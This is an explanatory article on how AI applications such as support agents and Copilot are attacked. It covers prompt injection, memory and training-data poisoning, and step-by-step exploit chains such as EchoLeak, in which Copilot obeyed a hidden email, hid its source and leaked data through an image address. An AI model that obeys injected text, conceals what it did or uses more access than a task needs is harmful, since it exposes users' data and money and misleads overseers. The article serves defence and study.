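# Security threats to AI applications compared with traditional application security

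## What is an AI application, and what do its attackers want?

An AI application is software in which a machine-learning model reads input and produces answers, decisions or actions. The model is usually a large language model (LLM), a program that continues a text one token, or word fragment, at a time, which lets it answer questions and follow instructions. Customer-service chatbots, coding assistants and email summarisers are all AI applications. Each also contains ordinary software, such as a web server, a database and a login system. Criminals have attacked such software for decades to steal data, lock owners out and demand a ransom, divert payments, or break into other machines. Attackers have the same aims when a company adds a language model, but they gain new ways to achieve them, because the model takes in text from strangers and often has permission to act on the company's behalf.

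The running example is an imaginary online shop with a support assistant. The assistant reads customer emails, searches the shop's internal documents, looks up orders and customer records, sends replies, and can refund up to $200. Saboo and Dong (2026) published working code for a similar support agent in *Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit*. Their agent reads a return request, works out any restocking deduction, writes the refund to a database and sends a confirmation. In their demonstration attack, a customer whose order cost $149 sends a single message telling the agent to refund $10,000. Their agent also writes and runs small programs, which the shop's assistant cannot do.

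### One email, followed through the application

Suppose a customer writes that a $60 lamp arrived with a cracked base and that she would like her money back.

The model's input begins with the system prompt, standing instructions in which the shop's developers explain what the assistant is for, how it should address people, and when the shop owes a refund. Code adds the customer's email, called the user message, below these instructions. It then searches the shop's internal documents and adds the passages that match, in this case perhaps the returns policy for breakable goods. Engineers call this step retrieval, or retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), and use it so the shop doesn't have to retrain a model whenever a policy changes. The instructions, email and policy together make up the context window, which is all the text the model has when it answers.

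*Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) also goes through a typical system stage by stage and identifies the security problem at each. At the input stage, the problem is distinguishing a trusted user's commands from other text, such as the contents of an email or a web page. The paper calls for every agent to have a well-defined human controller. For a personal assistant, that is plainly the person typing, but the person writing to the shop is a stranger. She may ask for a refund but may not set refund policy, yet a refund request and an instruction to change the policy would arrive in the same email.

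The model then continues the text, with no separate channel for commands. David C writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, that current models "simply do not enforce a security boundary between instructions and data". Attackers exploit this with prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow their instructions. The injection is indirect when the text arrives in content the model reads, such as a document, rather than from the user. For the shop, there is little difference between direct and indirect injection, because the user's message is an email that anybody can send.

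The model may output a reply, but for the lamp it will first output a tool call. A tool is a function the model can call, such as looking up an order or sending an email. The model cannot open a database or move money by itself. It produces short structured text that names a function and supplies details such as an order number, and ordinary code runs that function with the shop's credentials. The code then adds the order record to the context window and runs the model again. This time the model may call a tool to refund $60. On a later pass it writes the reply, and another tool call sends it. An application that takes several steps towards a goal and acts through tools is called an agent. Díaz and colleagues regard this loop as a risk in itself, because on every pass the model could misread something or hostile text could redirect the plan.

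The tool call issues the refund, so it matters where the shop enforces its $200 limit. If the limit appears only in the developer instructions, the model may not follow it. Saboo and Dong call such instructions "soft constraints", which an injected message can bypass and which may work differently after a model update. If the refund function itself rejects any refund over $200, no wording in an email can raise the limit.

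The final reply can do harm even though it is only text, because a mail program or browser turns parts of it into links and images. Díaz and colleagues warn that a crafted image address can carry private data out when the program fetches the picture. Many agents also have a memory that stores facts between conversations. Hostile text that gets into this memory can return to the context window in later conversations, including those with other customers if the developers have not kept users' memories separate.

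### The older vocabulary of application security

Application security's basic terms predate language models, and most of them apply to the shop. An asset is anything worth protecting, such as the shop's customer records, the money available for refunds, or its ability to answer customers. A vulnerability is a weakness that lets an attacker get at an asset. In conventional software it is typically a programming mistake, and such mistakes have become the most common way for attackers to get in. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), which draws on data from 2025, reports that 31% of breaches began with an exploited software flaw. The figure was 20% the year before, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*, and over the same period the abuse of stolen credentials fell from 22% to 13%.

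A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass from a less trusted part of a system to a more trusted one. In an ordinary web shop, the obvious boundary is between the customer's browser and the server, and programmers know to check whatever crosses it. *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge", 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, adds two more boundaries, at the model's input and output. It treats incoming web pages, uploaded documents and emails as hostile. It also says developers should treat the model as an untrusted author of code and validate its output before anything runs. The survey recommends handling tool results defensively too. Even a record from the shop's own order database may contain untrusted text, such as a delivery note typed by the customer.

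The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *least privilege* as restricting users to the minimum access that their assigned tasks require. The same rule applies to "processes acting on behalf of users", which fairly describes AI agents.

Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, formalizes the principle by defining an agent as a tuple A = (M, T, E, P), where M is the language model, T the set of tools, E the environment in which the tools run, and P the authority the agent holds. Risk arises when P exceeds the minimum needed for the task and spreads through the tools, especially when untrusted input influences the tool calls. In the lamp example, the shop's assistant needs to see only one order. If its database login gives it access to every customer's record, P exceeds what the task requires, even though there is no coding error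 to patch.

Agents also cannot be relied on to leave unneeded permissions unused. Goel gave a test agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 both simple file functions and a command shell. In four of ten runs, the agent used the shell for work that needed only the file functions. The sample is small, but the result is reason enough not to leave agents with permissions they do not need. Díaz and colleagues would go beyond a fixed minimum and narrow permissions to suit each task, so that an agent could not delete files while helping with creative writing, for instance.

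### What the attackers are after

Security engineers classify harm as a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* takes its definitions of the first two from US law. Confidentiality is "preserving authorized restrictions on information access and disclosure". Integrity is "guarding against improper information modification or destruction", which includes ensuring that information is authentic. The same standard, as quoted by the digital records research project InterPARES Trust, defines a loss of availability as a disruption of access to or use of information or an information system.

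Data theft attacks confidentiality. Fraud attacks integrity. A refund that the shop did not owe, for example, loses it money and also leaves a false entry in its books. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026), a mathematical treatment of prompt injection, gives an injected payment as its example of a lasting effect, and for that reason treats integrity as a goal alongside confidentiality. Ransomware, malicious software that typically encrypts a victim's files and demands payment to unlock them, attacks availability.

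Lateral movement means spreading from the first compromised component to other systems, accounts or agents. It is a means to all of these aims rather than an aim itself. *Lateral Movement*, an entry in MITRE's catalogue of attackers' methods, describes intruders who move through several systems and accounts to reach their real objective. For example, a thief who breaks into the shop's mailbox has little to sell until he gets from there to the customer database.

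| Attacker's goal | Conventional route | AI route |
|---|---|---|
| Data theft (confidentiality) | Exploit a software flaw or a stolen password and copy the database | Plant text that makes the model fetch records and send them out |
| Fraud (integrity) | Take over an account, or deceive an employee into paying | Get the model to make the payment with its own tool |
| Ransomware (availability) | Break in, spread, and encrypt the files | Enter through an agent that can run programs or change files |
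| Lateral movement (a means to all three) | Log in to the next machine with stolen credentials | Use an agent's permissions, or pass instructions on to another agent |

The evidence behind the right-hand column is uneven. In *Trust No AI*, Rehberger (2024) collected attacks that he and others had demonstrated, mostly on commercial AI products, and sorted them by the three properties. He lists eight scenarios under confidentiality, five under integrity and three under availability. The three availability scenarios are mild. In one, an email makes Microsoft's Copilot refuse to summarise it, which is far less serious than a company being unable to open its files. The case most relevant to ransomware, which he lists under confidentiality, is a web page that got an agent with control of a desktop computer to download and run a malicious program. MITRE's *Lateral Movement* entry in ATLAS, a separate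 catalogue for AI systems, describes agents as valuable targets because they commonly hold more permissions than standard user accounts.

Some researchers find the three properties too few for AI. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) keeps them, counting attacks that run up a victim's computing bill under availability, and adds five more: safety, privacy, fairness, accountability and "agency control". Agency control means that a model must not exceed the user's intent, its tools' privileges or the organisation's policy. These are reasonable goals, but the original three seem sufficient for theft, fraud and extortion, because an assistant that oversteps its authority does its damage by leaking something, altering it or making it unavailable.

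### Three kinds of event under one headline

News reports about AI and hacking mix attacks on AI applications with attacks that use AI as a tool and ordinary breaches of companies that sell AI. Only the first kind are threats to AI applications, and the 2026 attack on Instagram is an example. On the last weekend of May, intruders defaced the accounts of the Obama White House and of the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that instructions for tricking Meta's AI support assistant into resetting account passwords had been circulating on Telegram. Meta had introduced the assistant in March with the power to resolve account problems, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*. A spokesman said on 1 June that the company had fixed the issue, but more users reported losing their accounts the next day.

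How far this was a failure of AI is debatable. According to Krebs on Security, the assistant would add a new email address to an existing account as part of its normal reset procedure. A reset function that independently checked who owned the account would have blocked the change, whatever anyone had written to the chatbot.

When attackers use AI as a tool, the victim may not use any AI. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that Chinese hackers had used its chatbot Claude against roughly 30 companies and government agencies. CBS News reported that only a small number of the attacks succeeded. Ofonagoro (2026), in *AI Agents Used to Steal 600K+ Credit-Card Records*, reported that a single operator used AI agents to automate more than 100 attacks, compromise 27 organisations and steal more than 600,000 card records.

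Anthropic has also been a target. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the security start-up Cathedral said its AI agents had found paths into Anthropic's sales, HR and IT systems in under 12 hours, and that Anthropic confirmed limited access. The agents got in through third-party software, according to *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026), so this was not an attack on Claude. Such breaches are not specific to AI companies, and Verizon finds a third party involved in 48% of all breaches.

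NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, draft guidance that now uses "Super Intelligence" in place of "AI", likewise separates the security of AI systems from attacks that use AI, and treats defence that uses AI as a third category. NIST draws the three as overlapping circles, and they do overlap in practice. The shop's assistant runs on ordinary servers with ordinary flaws, and Verizon reports that attackers with AI now exploit known flaws within hours, when they used to need months. A breach at the company that supplies the shop's model could also expose customers' emails, even if nobody sent the assistant a hostile message.

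## Can prompt injection be fixed the way SQL injection was?

The software developer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in September 2022. He chose it for the likeness to SQL injection, a much older attack on databases that web developers now know how to prevent, according to *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026). A similar fix for language models is unlikely, despite what the name suggests, because the database fix depends on a formal grammar that separates commands from values, and the text that a language model reads has no such grammar.

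### How a parameterised query works

Suppose the shop's staff have a web page for finding customers by surname. The program behind it writes a request in SQL, the language in which most databases take commands, and pastes the surname between quotation marks:

`SELECT * FROM customers WHERE surname = 'Baker'`

The quotation marks show the database where the surname begins and ends. A search for O'Brien returns an error because the apostrophe closes the surname after the O, and the database reads the rest of the name as part of the command. This error is harmless, but somebody who typed valid SQL after the apostrophe could get the database to run it. David C notes that one ordinary field on a web page can let an attacker copy or alter the whole database, or even run code as the database server.

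A parameterised query prevents this. The program first sends the command with a placeholder where the surname belongs:

`SELECT * FROM customers WHERE surname = ?`

Once the database has parsed this command, the command can only compare one column with one value. The application sends the surname separately, and the database never parses it as a command. A search for O'Brien now finds him, and the database treats an attacker's SQL as a surname that matches no customer.

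This works without anyone recognising an attack, so it also covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) draws the same lesson from related flaws. In cross-site scripting, text that an attacker posts on a website runs as a program in other visitors' browsers. Developers contained it by encoding the text so that browsers display it instead of running it, and by restricting where scripts may come from. In a buffer overflow, overlong input spills into memory that controls the program. Engineers responded with length checks and with memory that cannot hold runnable code. The paper concludes that structural defences succeeded against this family of flaws where detection failed.

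These fixes were slow to take effect. According to David C, SQL injection became known in the 1990s and attacks peaked around 2010, when SQL was already at the core of many websites. He expects a similar wave of breaches if companies build language models into most of their software without planning for prompt injection.

### One sequence of tokens

Chat models have no reliable equivalent of SQL's placeholder. The shop's code can submit its standing instructions in one field and the customer's email in another, but software joins the fields into a single sequence of tokens before the model runs. Special markers show where each part begins, but they are also tokens in that sequence. The model acts on them only because it has learned to, and it does so imperfectly.

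*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) formally describes the input as *x = s‖u*, meaning trusted instructions *s* followed by untrusted text *u*. A single function *E* turns every token in both into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The word "refund" therefore starts out as the same vector whether it appears in the shop's instructions or in a stranger's email. The model then computes each new token, including those in tool calls, from a weighted mixture of the vectors before it, both trusted and untrusted.

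David C gives the example of a recruitment system that uses a model to score whether a CV meets the requirements for a job. One applicant hides a sentence in their CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The sentence might be in white type on a white page, so the recruiter doesn't see it, but the software extracts it with the rest of the text. The model's input now contains requests from both the recruiter and the applicant. The model predicts the next token from the whole input, and if the applicant's sentence changes that prediction enough, the CV passes.

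This is indirect prompt injection, because the recruiter is the user and the applicant never interacts with the system. Brodt and colleagues point out that indirect injection scales better for attackers than direct injection, since one poisoned web page can affect every user whose application retrieves it. Researchers have also hidden instructions in images and audio for models that accept them.

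Could a better model simply learn which text to trust? Pant and colleagues prove a limit on this. Suppose an observer looks at a vector inside the model and must say whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, with even odds beforehand. The lowest possible error rate is

*P* = ½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two populations of vectors are. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap at all. If TV is 0.98, even the best observer is wrong 1% of the time. They add that training on a finite number of examples cannot certify a model's behaviour over the infinitely many ways of encoding the same message.

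The theorem rules out a strict security guarantee for models built in today's usual way. It doesn't cover designs that process trusted and untrusted text separately, or that leave decisions about tools to an outside program. The overlap is certain for single words, because instructions and emails share a vocabulary, but Pant and colleagues assume it for vectors deeper in the model, which also reflect context. The guarantee would require that the model's decisions about tools, refusals and memory not change at all when an attacker re-encodes a text without changing its meaning. A model could fail to meet this requirement and still be hard to attack in practice.

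### The confused deputy

David C thinks developers should stop treating prompt injection as a kind of code injection. He prefers the older idea of a confused deputy, a program that an attacker tricks into using its privileges on the attacker's behalf. Developers can usually fix a classical confused deputy.

The Hacker News (2026) reported a fixable flaw in Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets Anthropic's model act inside a user's browser. Clicking a certain button starts one of nine preset tasks, such as reading the user's Gmail. The extension did not check whether a person or a program had made the click, so another installed extension could fake one and use Claude's access. The user still had to approve the task in the default mode, but not in the hands-off mode. Browsers record whether a click is genuine, and Manifold Security, the firm that found the flaw, says one added line of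 code would reject the fakes. Anthropic had not shipped that line by 14 July, eight releases after it received the report. The delay is hard to defend, but the flaw has a known remedy because the extension can check whether a click came from a person or a program.

The shop's assistant has no comparable check. It reads the developers' instructions, the returns policy and a stranger's email, and then outputs a request for a refund. The refund function receives the amount and the order number, but no record of which of the three texts led the model to make the request. David C therefore calls an LLM an "inherently confusable deputy" and argues that developers can reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks but cannot remove the risk. He advises them to assume that an attacker who can reach the model can use every tool the model can call. He also recommends reducing a model's privileges to those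 of whoever wrote the text it is reading. If a business cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he says, it may have picked a poor use for an LLM.

He cautiously predicts that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be. Narisetty and colleagues quote OpenAI as calling a full solution unlikely, even though the company has a commercial interest in saying otherwise.

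### A closer parallel than SQL

Brodt and colleagues also reject the SQL comparison, mainly because they think it understates the severity of prompt injection. They compare prompt injection with three kinds of code injection. These include script injection, in which the attacker's input runs as code in a language such as JavaScript or Python, and operating-system command injection, in which the input reaches the shell, the program administrators use to control a computer.

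| Attack | What executes the input | Same result every time? | Range of damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | Database engine | Yes | Mostly the database |
| Script injection | Language interpreter | Yes | The application, and potentially well beyond it |
| Operating-system command injection | System shell | Yes | The whole machine |
| Prompt injection | The LLM | No | Whatever the application's permissions and tools can reach |

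They find script injection the closest match because both attacks take over an application from the inside and gain its permissions. Both can cause widespread damage and even run the attacker's programs on the machine. In the shop, an attacker who gets SQL into the surname field reaches customer records, while one who gets instructions into the assistant's context window may reach the records, the outgoing mail and the refunds. With a coding assistant, the same kind of attack can give the attacker a command shell. Brodt and colleagues call such attacks "promptware" because they think the results resemble malware more than a corrupted database query.

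The comparison with SQL injection helps predict the damage prompt injection can do, but is of little help in fixing it. Developers contained script injection by encoding text so that browsers would no longer read it as code. That works because browsers follow exact rules, which language models do not. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, tested this with the punctuation that separates fields in a record. An attack on a database works only if the attacker's punctuation matches the expected syntax exactly, but the models often accepted punctuation that was only roughly right, including punctuation that the surrounding software had already neutralised for an ordinary parser.

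The same hostile email may fail on Monday and work on Tuesday. One clean test run is therefore weak evidence that an application is safe, and an attacker who can send more emails can keep trying.

### What training and marking achieve

Developers have two main ways to make a model itself more resistant to prompt injection. They can train it to rank instructions by source, so that the developers' instructions outrank the user's, and text from a web page or tool counts only as information. They can also mark outside text as data, for instance by enclosing it in tags or consistently altering its appearance. Microsoft found that marking makes injection harder, according to David C, who considers even simple tags worthwhile.

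Models have become much harder to fool with ordinary attacks, so a shop that chooses a resistant model gets real protection. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) asked agents to summarise a web page. The page contained a hidden command, written to look like a message from the user, to upload a file of secrets. The command worked in 0–2% of attempts on every model tested except one small open-weight model, where it worked in 26%. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models of the time. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, so they had more information than most real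 attackers do.

The way the models resist attacks is a problem. Ye and colleagues suspected that the models recognise familiar attacks without keeping track of where text comes from. To test this, they wrapped passages of ordinary web text in the markers for each of five roles in turn: system, user, the model's own reasoning, the model's answer, and tool output. They then trained a simple classifier to identify the role from the model's internal activity. Since the passages were the same for every role, the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers.

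They ran the classifier on a conversation about gardening. With the correct markers in place, it rated the model's reasoning as 85% likely, on average, to be reasoning. The average was 83% after they removed every marker and 85% when they labelled the entire conversation as user text. The model was relying on the text's style and largely ignoring the labels. An attacker cannot change the real labels but can imitate that style. When Ye and colleagues planted text that imitated a model's own reasoning, the upload attack succeeded in 56–70% of attempts. In a related test with harmful requests, rephrasing the same forged reasoning in a different style cut the success rate from 61% to 10%.

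Marking has limits for the same reason. A tag around an email helps only to the extent that the model gives the tag more weight than the words inside it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* describes such labels as useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary. It lists context regions with enforced types among the research directions that might provide one. Narisetty and colleagues cite a study of twelve published defences, in which attackers who knew the defences broke most of them more than 90% of the time. The broken defences included marking and special training, and the original evaluations of most had reported attack success rates near zero.

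Repeated attempts also make prompt injection more likely to succeed, whereas they do not weaken a parameterised query. Narisetty and colleagues report that an automated attacker succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. They describe this as a failure rate that climbs toward certainty, which slightly overstates it. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one of a hundred would succeed about 99% of the time, so some targets evidently resisted repeated attempts.

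*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) warns that even if training stopped models from obeying outside text, false data could still mislead them. It treats separating instructions from data as an open problem, "if attainable". Choi and colleagues demonstrated an attack that uses false data. They distinguish an agent's trusted data, such as the sender's address supplied by the mail system, from untrusted data, such as the body of the email. Their attack makes part of the body look like a trusted field. For example, a customer might make it appear that the shop's manager had written to approve a return, and the assistant would then do its normal job using a false record.

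Choi and colleagues found that injected instructions worked 0.0–0.7% of the time against agents with strong defences, while disguised data worked up to 50% of the time. A parameterised query can also store false data in a SQL database, but the database keeps the contents of a comment separate from the name of its author, whereas an agent can process one as the other.

### Four attacks in ten days

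In July 2026, four research teams published findings on AI agents within about ten days. The Next Web's *Four teams just broke AI agents four ways in ten days* (2026) presented the findings as four forms of one flaw. If that were right, it would be strong evidence that products from different companies share a weakness that no single company can patch.

The forged click in Claude for Chrome, one of the four, exploited an ordinary programming error. The Hacker News reports that it worked whichever Claude model the user had selected, because the bug is in the extension.

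Another came from the security firm Semgrep, where Katie Paxton-Fear and two colleagues poisoned an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. Ten tainted training examples were enough to make it write code with a hidden security hole, even for requests it had not been trained on. The work took about an hour and cost less than £75. This attack targets how the model is made, so a company could fall victim to it even if its model never reads text from strangers.

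PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* tracked connectors, the links that let chatbots use outside services such as Gmail, for six weeks and found that they often gained new tools and wider permissions. Of the 2,517 connectors tracked, 931 changed in that time, according to The Next Web. The study did not demonstrate an attack, but a company that reviews a connector once may soon be relying on an outdated review, which makes any successful injection harder to contain.

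Only the remaining case is clearly prompt injection. In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) sent a single email to agents with long-term memory. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent saved a false memory, did not reveal this in its reply, and later acted on the memory in a new session. The attack succeeded in 87.5% of 56 test cases on the agent OpenClaw running GPT-5.4, and in 71.4% on an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code software and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It also worked on two other agents and with a different kind of memory store.

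The Next Web's conclusion that "in each case the model behaves" and its surroundings fail does not fit its own examples. The model in Semgrep's example was itself corrupted, and the model in the email case treated a stranger's text as a reason to change its memory. In all four findings, agents rely on things nobody has checked, which is worrying but too general to count as a single flaw.

Studies that tried one technique on many products provide better evidence of a shared weakness. Choi and colleagues used disguised data to get the coding agents of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to run an attacker's commands, and all three companies acknowledged the reports. The Cloud Security Alliance describes a class of attacks that researchers demonstrated on five AI browsers in 2026. These attacks are "zero-click", meaning they don't need the victim to mistakenly click or approve anything. Willison writes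 in *The Summer of Johann* that one trick for leaking data through image links had already appeared in dozens of systems. All 13 models in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran failed at least sometimes, and certain strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and across several model families.

An attack that works on one model does not always work on another. Dziemian and colleagues also published 95 attacks that had succeeded against Alibaba's Qwen model but failed on every closed model they tried. Changing supplier might therefore protect the shop from a particular hostile email, but its new assistant would still read instructions and customers' emails as one text.

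## How is data stolen through an AI application?

To steal a customer database in the conventional way, thieves first have to break in, perhaps with a stolen password or through a flaw in a web server. Then they have to find data worth stealing and copy it to a machine they control without anyone noticing.

An AI assistant can give a data thief a way in, find the data and send it out. If a shop uses an assistant to answer email from the public, a thief can reach it by sending a message. The assistant can already search the shop's systems and log in to customer records, so the thief doesn't need to know where the data is kept. Its reply can then carry the data out. The thief may not have to specify which data to take. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes an attack on Microsoft's office assistant in which the hostile email left the model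 to pick out the most sensitive item it could see.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data through an AI application: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate outward. Untrusted content is any text or image that an attacker can get the model to process. Outward communication includes sending email, loading a picture from a website, and showing the user a link, since each can carry data out. Sometimes a single tool supplies all three capabilities. Willison's example is a connector for the code-hosting site GitHub, which could open private code, read public bug reports that anyone can file, and publish proposed changes.

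The shop's assistant has all three capabilities, so it is worth asking what happens when the shop takes each one away.

One defence is to remove the assistant's access to private data, so that it can search only what the shop already publishes. A hostile email can still take control of the assistant, but there is no private data to steal. However, the assistant also can't find the order for the broken lamp. A less drastic change is to have the lookup tool return only the orders of the customer who wrote, with ordinary code identifying that customer from a verified login. This follows David C's advice on privileges. An attacker who writes to the shop could then get only their own order history. Internal documents need the same care, so a wholesale price list should not be among the files the assistant searches when answering strangers.

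Removing untrusted content is hard. The shop could stop the assistant from reading customers' emails and let only employees ask it questions, but this would make it much less useful for customer support. Even then, a hostile delivery note in the order database would reach the model when an employee asked about that order.

Outward communication is hard for this shop to restrict because the thief wrote the email and so receives the reply. Stripping links and images from replies is a sensible start, but the text can still contain stolen data. A company whose assistant answers only its own employees is easier to protect, because an outsider would need a hidden channel to get the data. The shop could let the model choose among, say, eight fixed letters, with code filling in the order number and the amount. The choice of letter could then carry at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information, so stealing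 one 16-digit number would take about 18 emails. The replies would also sound less natural.

Limiting the private data therefore looks like the best option for the shop, since the assistant's job is to read and answer strangers' emails. This would not stop an attacker from using a hostile email to obtain a refund, because the trifecta describes only data theft.

Some companies would rather keep all three capabilities and buy a product that detects hostile text. Willison is "deeply suspicious" of such products. Their makers typically advertise that they catch 95% of attacks, which he considers a failing grade in web security.

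### EchoLeak, step by step

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs, answers an employee's questions by searching that employee's mailbox, files and chats. Outsiders cannot use it, but they can send the employee an email. Goldman (2025) reports in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* that researchers at the start-up Aim Security spent about three months working out how Copilot functioned. In January 2025 they found a way to steal data with one email. They called it EchoLeak, and it is listed in the public catalogue of software flaws as CVE-2025-32711.

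The email first had to get past a classifier, a program that Microsoft had trained to recognise prompt injection and block it from reaching the model. The classifier missed the email because the researchers addressed their instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned Copilot or AI. Ravia, who led the research group, thinks such an email is inherently difficult to detect because the same words could be an ordinary request from one person to another.

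The email then sat unused in the mailbox until the employee asked Copilot a question that its search matched to the email. Such search systems often split long texts into passages and retrieve those closest in meaning to the question. The researchers did not know the details of Microsoft's system, so they wrote a long email that covered many common office subjects and repeated the instructions under each. Copilot then retrieved it in response to questions on various topics.

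Copilot now had an outsider's text in its context window next to the company's internal files. Reddy and Gujral (2025) point out in *EchoLeak*, a case study of the attack, that the missing safeguard was least privilege. Copilot followed the outsider's instructions using an employee's permission to read internal files, which the outsider did not have. This is another example of the confused deputy problem. Ravia calls it an "LLM scope violation", meaning that untrusted text makes the model use trusted data without the user's consent.

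To get the data out, the instructions led the model to attach the sensitive item to the end of a web address and include that address in its answer. Microsoft had foreseen this, and Copilot removed links to outside sites before the employee saw them. But links can be written in more than one notation, and the filter recognised only the usual one, while the software that displayed the answer processed the others too.

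At this stage, the attacker would still have needed the employee to click a link. The researchers removed that step by using an image instead. The browser would fetch the image automatically, and the stolen data in the image's address would appear in the attacker's server log.

Copilot's web page had another safeguard, a content security policy, which lists the sites from which the browser may load images. The attacker's site was not on the list, but a Microsoft Teams service was, and that service would fetch any address it was given. The browser sent its request to the Teams service, as the policy allowed, and the service forwarded it to the attacker.

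Finally, Copilot normally shows the sources of an answer, which might have revealed the email. The attacker wrote in the email that its reader should not refer to it, and Copilot complied. Reddy and Gujral say the employee would have seen nothing more suspicious than a broken image.

Two of these safeguards, the link filter and the list of approved sites, are standard web security measures, and they failed in ways that also occur in traditional applications. Engineers can fix a filter that misses one way of writing a link, or remove from the list a service that forwards requests to any address. They have no equally exact fix for the classifier or for the mixing of outside text with internal files.

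"Zero-click" is also not quite accurate in the accounts by Ravia and by Reddy and Gujral, where nothing happens until the employee asks Copilot something. Goldman's article instead describes Copilot as scanning mail in the background. Even if the employee has to ask a question, they don't have to open the email or make a mistake, and somebody who has Copilot will presumably use it.

### Microsoft's repair, and the later leaks

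Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers in May 2025, and Aim published the details on 11 June. Microsoft told Fortune that its customers were unaffected. It also said in its notice about the flaw that nobody had exploited it in the wild, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. The US cybersecurity agency CISA also lists no exploitation in its assessment, which is included in the flaw's entry at GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). EchoLeak was thus a demonstration against a live product, though Reddy and Gujral call it the first "real-world" exploit of its type.

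Microsoft took five months to fix the flaw, which Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss told Goldman was very long for a flaw of this kind. Microsoft tried a fix in April, then found more problems in May. Gruss said the delay was partly because the flaw was new, so Microsoft had to find the right teams and explain it to them.

Willison (2025) called EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Ravia argues that it was new because earlier attacks either required the user to point the chatbot at hostile material or severely restricted what data could leave. Both seem right. The route the data took out was familiar, but nobody had previously shown it working on a major product with so little help from the victim.

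In his essay on the trifecta, Willison lists 17 cases of this sort between April 2023 and June 2025, including several versions of ChatGPT, Google's Bard, Amazon Q and Slack. He writes that vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the route through which the data left. This is reasonable because an exact rule can check a web address. But the model will still follow a stranger's instructions, so the theft becomes possible again if another route opens.

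In June 2026, *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) described a chain of flaws that let an attacker steal emails, private files and login codes from Microsoft Copilot's enterprise search if the victim clicked one link. In August, Taler's firm, Varonis, revealed another leak, CoSnitch, which combined hostile links with false entries in Copilot's memory, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*. Microsoft patched both.

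On 3 December 2026, the group that had found EchoLeak, now part of the security company Cato Networks, published three more zero-click attacks on Copilot. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents them as a sequel. A single email was again enough. The data left through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code that Copilot ran (*Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot*, AIAIAI.FYI, 2026). According to Microsoft's documentation, the sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain such code, blocked outgoing traffic, but the block failed. Microsoft fixed all three routes between 17 September and 15 November, and Cato knows of no real attacks.

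A more thorough remedy is to keep outsiders' text away from internal files altogether. Reddy and Gujral note that Microsoft's patches reportedly added an option to stop Copilot from drawing on external emails in certain contexts. However, an assistant restricted in this way cannot use what customers and suppliers have written, and many companies will find that unacceptable.

### Salesforce, Google, Atlassian and xAI

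Similar leaks turned up in other companies' products. In July 2025 the security firm Noma reported a flaw it called ForcedLeak in Salesforce's Agentforce, a platform for agents that work with sales records. An attacker could type instructions into a public enquiry form, and when an employee later asked the agent to process the enquiry, it could send out email addresses, details of pending sales and historical records, according to SC Media's *New Salesforce AI agent vulnerability enables data compromise*. In Noma's demonstration, the data went to a web domain that was on Salesforce's approved list but whose registration had lapsed, so anybody could buy it for as little as $5 (The Hacker News, 2025). Salesforce recovered the domain and now restricts its agents to approved addresses. In April 2026 another firm, Capsule Security, demonstrated data theft through public forms in both Agentforce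 and Microsoft's Copilot Studio, according to OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026).

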